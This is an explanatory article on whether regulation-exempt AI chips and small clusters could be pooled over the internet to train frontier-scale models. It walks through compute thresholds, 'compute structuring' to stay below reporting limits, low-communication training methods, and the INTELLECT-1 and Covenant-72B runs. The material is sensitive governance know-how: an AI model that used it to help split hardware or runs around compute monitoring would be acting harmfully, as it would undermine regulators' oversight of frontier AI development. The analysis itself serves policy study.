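# Pooling exempt AI chips and small clusters to train frontier-scale models

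## Background: how AI hardware is counted and why exempt items can add up

Existing and proposed rules that limit AI hardware usually exempt small items. Most consumer graphics cards need no export licence, and under most proposals a university department with a dozen AI chips would have nothing to declare. An exempt device is a chip or cluster that falls below a rule's size limit or outside its definition. Pooling means using hardware in separate locations or with separate owners for one training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. It matters to regulators because individually harmless devices may together reach the scale that the rule's drafters wanted to control.

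If a rule exempts every item up to size X but doesn't limit the number of items, n exempt items can add up to n × X, so the total has no limit. For example, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which is the capacity of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If 2,600 people each owned 15 H100s, all of them would be exempt, but together they would have 39,000 chips. In theory, that is enough to complete, in 100 days, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's AI law SB 53 starts to apply. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that chips in 2,600 places work together as smoothly as chips in one building.

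### Units and terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP counts an amount of arithmetic, so it measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs that arithmetic. The two are easy to confuse, not least because many writers use "FLOPS" for both. A simple formula connects them:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

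Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that chips reach in practice. It is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, assumes 30% for a large data centre. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The 39,000 chips above, at 30% utilisation for 8.64 million seconds, therefore perform almost exactly 10²⁶ FLOP. One 15-chip cluster working alone would need about 700 years for the same run.

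Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore allows sixteen H100s, six B200s or twenty-one Ascend 910Cs. Estimates are much rougher when analysts make them from outside a building, without knowing which chips are in it. For Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye estimate 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

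The unit measures arithmetic and is a poor guide to a chip's memory or the speed of its links to other chips, both of which matter a lot when hardware has to work together over a distance. Chips also work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so a limit in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless the drafters specify the number format.

A cluster is a set of chips with a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. Where a cluster ends is partly a matter of choice. Epoch AI's public directory of data centres counts buildings as one site if they are within roughly 10 km of each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. This is sensible for a catalogue of buildings but would give odd results for pooling, because two unconnected halls on one campus count as one site, while two halls in different cities that train the same model count as two.

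Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining the model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The same chips can be used for both stages and for inference, so a count of chips measures the capacity for training but not how much of that capacity is used for it.

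### How large frontier runs are now

The leading AI labs mostly keep their training compute secret, so outside figures are estimates. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure was lower than many people had expected. The models below that threshold included some that advanced the frontier of capability, and some took far less compute. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN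 (2026) writes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls the news really bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov is more cautious. Nesov notes that "most" means the largest Claude models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that an agreement depends on the compute at which the dangerous capabilities appear. Nesov guesses that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods. These are an outsider's guesses, but the reading of "most" is plainly right. A fair summary is that 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a very capable model by 2026 standards, and that the biggest runs are several times larger.

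For pooling, reducing the compute needed for training has the same effect as adding hardware. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 195,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 30% utilisation, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a fifth as many. If algorithms keep improving, the number of exempt devices needed for a given capability will keep falling while the limit in the rule stays the same.

The largest single site in Epoch AI's directory is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and a power draw of 1,246 megawatts. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, which OpenAI uses, is second, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. Matching its capacity would take about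 98,000 clusters of 15 H100s each.

"Frontier scale" can describe the compute used in a single training run or the total capacity of a frontier laboratory. A pool that needs 100 days to do what Colossus 2 does in three can complete a frontier-scale run, but it has far less capacity than a frontier laboratory, which also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. No pool has yet completed a run that large. The largest models that contributors had pretrained over the internet as of December 2025 used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI puts at about a thousandth of the largest runs.

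### Why rules exempt small items

Some of the reasons are practical. Millions of home computers have graphics cards that people use for games, video editing and small experiments, so a duty to register each card would fall almost entirely on people who will never train a large model. Universities and small companies need modest clusters for ordinary research. An inspector's visit to a ten-chip cluster costs about as much as a visit to a hundred-chip cluster but covers a tenth of the capacity.

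The other reason is that only a few organisations have so far held the computing capacity that worries regulators. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that large data centres attract regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a small number of organisations. The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly write in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could deliver the compute for a frontier model, even when all of each company's locations are added up. A regulator can therefore watch a dozen companies and miss little that matters.

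Exempting small amounts of AI hardware from monitoring is a harmless way to save effort only if the exempt hardware cannot be pooled to train frontier-scale models. Epoch AI says that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will continue to lag far behind the frontier. If that assumption fails, the exemption leaves a gap in monitoring whose size nobody has measured.

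### What a rule can count

A rule on AI computing usually applies to the chip, the cluster, the training run or the owner. That choice largely determines what kind of pool falls outside the rule.

Export controls often apply to each chip separately. A seller needs a licence for any chip above a certain performance threshold and none for a chip below it. This is simple to administer because a chip's specification is public and does not change after the sale. But the rule does not count the weaker chips, so a seller can export ten thousand chips just under the threshold without a licence.

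A cluster limit, such as the draft treaty's 16 H100-equivalents, closes part of that gap. Ten thousand cards wired together in one hall count as a large cluster, no matter how weak each card is. But the limit applies to each cluster separately, so an owner can have an exempt cluster in each of fifty towns unless the definition also covers hardware that works together over ordinary internet links.

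Rules can also count the operations in a training run, as SB 53 does. This seems the cleanest approach because the total in FLOP is the same whether the computation happens in one building or a thousand. However, an inspector can't find a run the way they can find a building. Someone has to add up its operations, and each contributor to a large pool may know only its own share. A run threshold also misses what efficient developers can do below it. McCandlish makes this point about 10²⁶ FLOP, and IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models. At that threshold, the pool in the opening example shrinks from 2,600 clusters to 260.

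The last candidate is the owner, which means the regulator adds up everything that one person or company holds at any location. Heim and Pilz rely on this approach when they argue in Transformer that fears about scattered training are overstated. A government could track the technology giants' chip purchases even if those companies spread the chips over many sites, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of capacity from them. Counting by owner would catch someone who holds fifty small clusters, but it would miss fifty people who each hold one. It also requires the regulator to know which companies are affiliated with each other.

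None of these counts adds up exempt hardware across owners. That requires an aggregate cap, a rarer kind of rule that limits the total of all exempt items in a country or under a treaty.

### One coordinator or many contributors

Whether counting hardware by owner is enough depends on who is pooling it. Kryś and colleagues argue that policy debate has conflated two situations. In what they call distributed training, a central organisation trains one model across several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and no central entity coordinates the work. "Multi-site training" would be a clearer name for the first, because engineers have long used "distributed" for any training on more than one chip, which today includes all serious training.

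The paper sorts training examples by the number of parties and the number of places. One party trained Grok 3 in one place. OpenAI, also a single party, trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. Many contributors in many places trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect. The remaining combination, many parties putting their hardware in one place, is so far hypothetical.

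Companies spread training across sites mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, about four times what Colossus 2 draws now, and few places can supply that much at one point on the grid. The people behind decentralised projects, by contrast, want models that no large company controls. The field's start-ups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025.

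Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol has yet eliminated central control, so strictly decentralised training has no full examples. A project may still depend on one server to combine the results, or on an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. Ownership is probably the more useful test for a hardware rule. A count by owner can in principle find the total if one organisation owns all the small clusters, however many sites there are. But if thousands of independent people own them, each holding is small and truthfully reported, and nobody's records show the total. Heim and Pilz's reassurance is convincing for a single owner, but it was never really about the case of many independent owners.

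Kryś and colleagues also discuss compute structuring, which means dividing a workload, or a holding of hardware, into parts that each fall below a regulatory threshold. It is similar to structuring in banking, where someone splits a large cash deposit into several that each stay below the reporting limit. In their example, a developer splits one training run into smaller workloads and runs them in parallel with different cloud providers, so that each provider sees an unremarkable customer. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect this from the volume and destination of the data that the parts exchange, but only if the providers share information with one another. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

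Pooling, unlike structuring, does not imply intent. A few thousand enthusiasts who train an open model together may pass a threshold without anyone having planned to avoid it. A rule against deliberate splitting would not cover them, although their hardware could add up to just as much.

### Why slow links seemed to rule pooling out

For years the best reason to disregard all this was technical. It comes from the way a model learns, which is by repeating one short procedure a very large number of times:

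1. A chip takes a batch of text, and the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it.
2. The training program compares the predictions with the real text and expresses the error as a single number, the loss.
3. Working backwards through the model, the chip calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The resulting list, with one entry for every parameter, is the gradient.
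4. The program moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient.

One chip would take far too long over this, so developers use data parallelism. Each chip or group of chips holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and works on its own share of the batch. With N replicas there are N different gradients, and before step 4 the replicas exchange and average them:

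g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

All the replicas then apply the same average and remain identical. Without the exchange, each replica would train only on its own data and drift from the others, so a thousand contributors would end up with a thousand poorly trained models.

Training over the internet is slow because a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so every exchange moves about as much data as the model itself contains. Data centres use special cables for this traffic. Epoch AI calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per entry, sending the gradient and receiving the average would take about eight days. Training the model took roughly 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years. For the replicas to synchronise in under ten minutes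 on such a connection, the model could have no more than about 600 million parameters.

In a less extreme example from Kryś and colleagues, a replica needs 4 seconds to process its share of a batch. If the exchange takes 1 second, the chips sit idle for a fifth of the time. If it takes 60 seconds, they compute for only 4 seconds out of every 64, a utilisation of 6.25%. At that rate, sixteen nodes (self-contained units of hardware in a pool) would together do as much useful work as one node that never had to wait.

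Extra bandwidth can't remove all the delay in sending data between computers. Every connection along the route adds a fixed delay, as the researcher Ege Erdil explains in Transformer, and distance adds more, since light in a fibre-optic cable travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Erdil concluded that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. In a later review, Epoch AI judged such training technically feasible at frontier scale but doubted that the contributors could gather enough hardware this decade.

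The two verdicts differ mostly because of one assumption. The 5,000 years and the 6.25% both assume that replicas exchange complete gradients after every batch. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let replicas train independently for hundreds of steps between exchanges.

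## Training copies of a model over slow links

The estimate by Epoch AI that DeepSeek v3 would need 5,000 years over home connections rests on two lines of arithmetic:

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

total time = number of exchanges × time per exchange

The factor of 2 covers sending the gradient and receiving the average. There is one exchange per batch, and DeepSeek v3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million. The total excludes the time for the training itself.

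Contributors can't do much about their bandwidth, and a capable model needs a lot of parameters. The remaining options are to make fewer exchanges and to send fewer bits in each one. Researchers have found ways to cut both numbers by large factors.

### Synchronising less often

The oldest idea is to let each replica train alone for a while and then average the replicas' parameters. McMahan and colleagues used it in 2017 for federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without their owners' data leaving the phones. The general method is called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure. For a time, it looked unpromising for large models. Ortiz and colleagues concluded in 2021, from experiments on image recognition, that local SGD has problems at scale.

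Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, revived the idea for language models. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and one round of it has five steps:

1. **Copy.** Each of k replicas starts from the same shared parameters: θᵢ = θ.
2. **Train alone.** Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. The inner steps use AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which adapts the step size to each parameter.
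3. **Form the pseudo-gradient.** Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. The result has one entry per parameter, as a gradient does, but it records the whole movement over H steps.
4. **Average.** The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients over the slow link and compute Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. **Apply the outer update.** With m as a running total of past updates, m ← βm + Δ and then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm). The new θ is the starting point for the next round.

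The running total m, called momentum, keeps the model moving in directions on which successive rounds agree. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate α to 0.7 and the momentum coefficient β to 0.9.

DiLoCo reduces to older methods in two special cases. If α = 1 and β = 0, the outer update becomes θ ← (θ₁ + … + θₖ) / k, which is plain parameter averaging. If H = 1 and the inner step is a simple gradient step, the replicas average their gradients after every batch, which is ordinary data parallelism.

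For N inner steps in total, the replicas exchange data N/H times instead of N times, so the traffic falls in proportion to H. Applied to the DeepSeek v3 example, with the batch size unchanged, the formula gives these times for communication alone:

| Inner steps between exchanges (H) | Exchanges | Total at 32 bits per entry | Total at 4 bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235,000 | 5,300 years | 670 years |
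| 30 | 7,800 | 180 years | 22 years |
| 100 | 2,350 | 53 years | 6.7 years |
| 500 | 470 | 11 years | 1.3 years |

The bottom row is not a practical plan, because no home computer could hold DeepSeek v3. But exchanging updates every 500 steps at 4 bits per value cuts communication by a factor of 4,000.

Douillard and colleagues tested whether a model with 150 million parameters still learns well with less communication. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight replicas each trained for 64,000 more steps and exchanged pseudo-gradients every 500 steps. The final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute. DiLoCo therefore did slightly better with a 500th of the communication.

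How well DiLoCo compares depends on the baseline. A single replica that used the same total compute as DiLoCo's eight, by making eight times as many updates in sequence, took eight times as long but reached a better perplexity of 14.72. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiLoCo gives up some compute efficiency for speed, and they saw diminishing returns beyond eight replicas.

They also varied H from 50 to 2,000. At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the traffic. The method also tolerated unreliable contributors. When each replica had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1%. Final quality depended on total compute and hardly at all on whether replicas were available early or late in the run. All these models were tiny, with 60 million to 400 million parameters, and every replica worked at the same speed.

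### Sending fewer bits

The simplest way to shrink a pseudo-gradient is quantisation, which means storing each entry with fewer bits. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes an 8-bit version. For each block of parameters, the software takes the range within six standard deviations of the mean and divides it into 256 equal buckets. It sends each entry's bucket number and a table of the average value in each bucket. The receiving machine looks up the values and adds them at 32-bit precision, so rounding errors don't build up in the sum.

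In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) used only 4 bits per entry and found no loss of quality in models with up to a billion parameters.

A more drastic option is to leave most entries out. In Top-k sparsification, each replica sends only the k entries with the largest magnitude and treats the rest as zero. In an early test by the Streaming DiLoCo team, this noticeably reduced quality, and dropping entries at random reduced it further.

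Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, offer an explanation. They suspect that DiLoCo's momentum preserves the directions of the few large entries that get through, so that those directions dominate later updates. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared momentum and gives each replica r its own error-feedback buffer eᵣ, which stores whatever the replica has not yet sent:

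cᵣ = β eᵣ + Δᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(cᵣ))

eᵣ ← cᵣ − sᵣ

θ ← θ − α (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) / R

Here cᵣ is the new pseudo-gradient plus the leftovers from earlier rounds, and sᵣ is the message that the replica sends. Q is quantisation to 2 bits, R is the number of replicas, and β is 0.95, so the leftovers slowly fade.

Suppose an entry changes by 0.3 in every round, and only entries above 1 are sent. The buffer holds 0.3 after the first round, about 0.59 after the second and 0.86 after the third. In the fourth round the total reaches 1.11 and is sent. Small but consistent changes therefore reach the shared model a few rounds late. The buffer also has much of the same effect as momentum, because it adds up changes over several rounds.

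Sarfi and colleagues trained models of 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, with eight replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both used H = 15. Multiplying the size of each message by the number of exchanges gives the traffic that each replica sends:

| Method | Share of entries sent | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total sent per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
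| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When it sends 3.12% of the entries, SparseLoCo almost matches ordinary training with about a 900th of the traffic. Sending more entries raised the loss, to 2.77 at 25%, probably because a replica that sends nearly everything has an almost empty buffer and loses the benefit of momentum. Entries quantised to 2 bits worked as well as 32-bit ones, but 1-bit entries ruined the model, with a loss of 4.79.

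In a larger test, with 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and H = 50, SparseLoCo's loss was 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training. The gap to ordinary training is small, but it widens with more replicas.

### Training during the exchange

In DiLoCo, every replica stops training while the pseudo-gradients are exchanged. The link is idle for most of the round and then has to carry the pseudo-gradients for the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) spreads this traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronising each fragment on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, one synchronises at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but the link never carries more than one fragment at a time. A 24-layer model has eight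 fragments, so its peak load falls by a factor of eight.

The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each replica applies the outer update to its stored copy of the old fragment. It then blends the result with the version it has been training, for example in equal parts. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten inner steps barely affected the loss. Douillard and colleagues still recommend at most five, since longer delays save little extra time.

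They compared the full method, with 4-bit entries and H = 100, against ordinary data parallelism on a model with a billion parameters. In training on 250 billion tokens, the ordinary method exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, a 400-fold reduction. Both reached a loss of 2.45. They estimate that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run 8.75, compared with 6.75 on an infinitely fast link.

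These results come from only two replicas. The bandwidth figures come from a simulation that ignores the connections inside each site. In it, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required between 1 and 5 gigabits per second for models of 1 to 100 billion parameters. A data centre can easily supply that, but it is at least sixteen times the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Dividing the model into fragments seems essential to the method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes tests at 1.5 billion parameters that overlapped training and communication without dividing the model. Training diverged, meaning the loss rose uncontrollably, after about 900 steps with H = 100 and about 500 steps with H = 30. The overlap also saved negligible time at low bandwidth. If 100 inner steps take 38 minutes and exchanging the whole model takes 8 minutes, five steps of overlap last 1.9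 minutes and cover less than a quarter of the exchange. With eight fragments, each exchange takes about a minute and fits within the overlap.

### INTELLECT-1, the first large public run

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. The training took about 6×10²² FLOP. Thirty companies and individuals lent the hardware. The run began with four nodes and grew to 14, each with eight H100s, for a maximum of 112 chips on three continents. The links between nodes carried 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, so even the slowest was about eight times as fast as a typical home upload.

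Jaghouar and colleagues used DiLoCo with 8-bit pseudo-gradients and, to be on the safe side, only 100 inner steps. Synchronising 100 times less often with entries a quarter of the size cut the traffic 400-fold. The inner steps took about 38 minutes, and the length of the exchange depended on where the nodes were:

| Location of nodes | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
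| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Elsewhere, the same report puts the global exchange at 7 to 10 minutes, and some exchanges took twice the median. Connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the bandwidth between nodes and reordered the ring along which they passed data to avoid the slowest links.

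Nodes could join and leave during the run. Each sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. A new node had to download the current model from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and Prime Intellect chose to pause the other nodes during the download. Letting them continue also worked, but it caused small jumps in the new nodes' loss. The run survived most departures, but when four of twelve nodes left at the same time, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

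INTELLECT-1's performance was modest. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, released in 2023 and also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 did worse than both on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Differences in training data could explain some of these gaps. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's overall capability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model from about the same time that used a similar amount of compute. This suggests that the slow links did not greatly harm the model, though one such match is weak evidence.

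### Covenant-72B

The largest run so far to train full replicas over the internet produced Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, which is eight times the compute used for INTELLECT-1 and roughly 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

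The run used SparseLoCo with H = 30, meaning each replica sends a message every 30 steps. The software divides the model's parameters into chunks of 4,096 and picks the 64 largest entries in each. Each chosen entry needs 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 2¹² = 4,096. A chunk therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold compression. Combined with sending only every 30 steps, this cuts each replica's uploads about 4,400-fold.

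Each contributor trained for 20 minutes and then synchronised. Lidin and colleagues report that synchronising took 70 seconds on average, with no contributor downloading faster than 500 megabits per second or uploading faster than 110. The chips therefore spent 94.5% of the time computing.

Those figures do not fit together. At 146-fold compression, one peer's message for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, and each peer downloads the messages of up to 19 others. Downloading 19 messages in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. At 500 megabits per second it would take about ten minutes, and the share of time spent computing would fall below 70%. The limits may have been in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as high. Either way, the 94.5% figure is not good evidence about home connections. The download also grows with the number of peers, so this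 arrangement could not simply expand from twenty peers to thousands.

Fewer peers took part than the team had expected, so they kept the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to lengthen the schedule. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, they lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

### Admitting and scoring unknown peers

INTELLECT-1 accepted only contributors its organisers had approved, but anyone could join Covenant-72B without giving a name. An anonymous contributor can damage the shared model by submitting a faulty or malicious pseudo-gradient, and because the project pays contributors in cryptocurrency, some will try to collect the reward without doing the work.

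The solution is a scoring system called Gauntlet, which runs on the Bittensor blockchain. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. A participant called a validator checks the pseudo-gradients that peers submit. The main test is whether a submission improves the model:

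LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − cΔ, D)

L is the loss on a random sample of training data D, and c is a small step size. A useful pseudo-gradient lowers the loss and gets a positive score. The test is too slow to run on every peer in every round, so validators in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could evaluate only five peers at a time. Raw scores also vary a lot between rounds, so Gauntlet uses them only to rank the peers evaluated together. It then uses the rankings to update each peer's long-term rating, much as a chess federation updates players' ratings after each game.

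A peer could still cheat by copying someone else's submission. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of data and applies the loss test twice, once on that portion and once on random data. A peer that trained on its portion should usually improve the model more there than on the random data. A copier shows no such difference, and its score drifts towards zero.

Checks that take less compute cover many more peers. The validator checks whether a submission arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the peer's parameters with its own to see whether the peer's copy of the model is up to date. Each failure cuts part of the peer's score by a quarter.

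Only the best-scoring peers contribute to the shared model, up to 20 per round for Covenant-72B. An average of 24.4 peers made submissions each round and 16.9 were included in the update, while at least 70 took part over the run. A few spare peers were kept so they could quickly replace any that dropped out. The software also rescales each submission relative to the median size so that no single peer dominates the average.

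Lidin and colleagues admit that Gauntlet can miss bad behaviour, and that it can accept a harmful submission before the sender's score falls. Although the system is open to contributors, it still depends on a few central points. In the 2025 version, the validator with the most cryptocurrency at stake chose the contributing peers and supplied the official copy of the model. In both runs, all the pseudo-gradients passed through commercial cloud storage.

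The reward formula in the 2025 design also favours large peers. It pays in proportion to the square of the gap between a peer's score and the lowest score, so someone with ten graphics cards earns more by running them as one peer than as ten. If the score grew in proportion to the hardware, the single peer would earn ten times as much as the ten combined. This may be sensible engineering, but it discourages the many small contributors people often imagine behind a decentralised model.

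### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's Llama-2-70B and K2, from the open-source project LLM360. They also included INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B, which Nous Research trained over the internet with approved contributors. Scores are percentages of correct answers, without examples in the prompt. The compute row is again calculated at six FLOP per parameter per token.

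| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained over | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6×10²² | 2.9×10²³ | 4.8×10²³ | 5.5×10²³ | 8.4×10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
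| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (school and professional knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

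Covenant-72B is clearly comparable to the two data-centre models. It beats K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama-2-70B on two, with less compute than either. This result was not guaranteed, since Consilience 40B used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but its MMLU score matches random guessing on four-option questions. Its developers used a different optimiser, DeMo, which compresses the gradient heavily but exchanges it after every step. Its scores are for the checkpoint from its first run, and training was still going on.

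Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with K2 and Llama-2-70B is not a controlled experiment. The models differ in their data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of training tokens. Llama-2-70B dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at choosing training text. Better data could therefore hide a loss of quality caused by the slow links.

Near the end of Covenant-72B's training, the team switched to about 14 billion tokens of selected text, including instructions, code and mathematics. This text made up little more than 1% of the training tokens, but it raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Before the switch, Covenant-72B scored below both data-centre models on that test.

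A controlled experiment would train the same model on the same data twice, once over slow links and once in a data centre. Sarfi and colleagues consider this too expensive at 72 billion parameters. Their controlled comparisons stop at 2 billion parameters, and those for Streaming DiLoCo stop at 4 billion. The benchmark table is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent 72-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't measure how much compute the slow links wasted.

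### What hardware the peers had

Covenant AI expected every peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, partly because each replica needs so much memory. A replica has to store every parameter, plus two more numbers per parameter for the AdamW optimiser. At 32 bits each, these take up 12 bytes per parameter, or about 870 gigabytes for Covenant-72B.

A B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each peer had at least 20 H100-equivalents. Scher's draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16, so every peer would have been too large to qualify. Covenant-72B therefore shows that strangers can train a large model together, but not that they can do it with exempt hardware. INTELLECT-1 is the better example of training on exempt hardware, because a node with eight H100s is only half the limit. However, its nodes were in at most eight data centres, so some sites must have held two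 or more when all 14 nodes were running.

No larger run of this kind seems to have followed by mid-2026. In July, Sarfi and colleagues still described the 72-billion-parameter run as the largest reported. The same month, Pluralis Research presented Pluralis-8B in *Agora* (2026). That model has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, using about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute. But its 330 nodes were mostly consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, and nodes joined and left over 40 days. At 12 bytes per parameter, a full replica takes about 100 gigabytes, more than any consumer card can hold, so each node stored only part of the model.

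## Splitting a model across devices too small to hold it

Most home hardware can't take part in DiLoCo or its successors, mainly because it lacks the memory to hold a replica of the model. Speed is less of an obstacle, because a slow card could take a smaller share of the data.

### How much memory training takes

During training, a chip stores several numbers for every parameter. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in large runs, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter for the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. The 12-byte estimate for Covenant-72B left out the gradients and a 16-bit working copy of the parameters.

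| What the chip stores | Bytes per parameter | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameters (16-bit) | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
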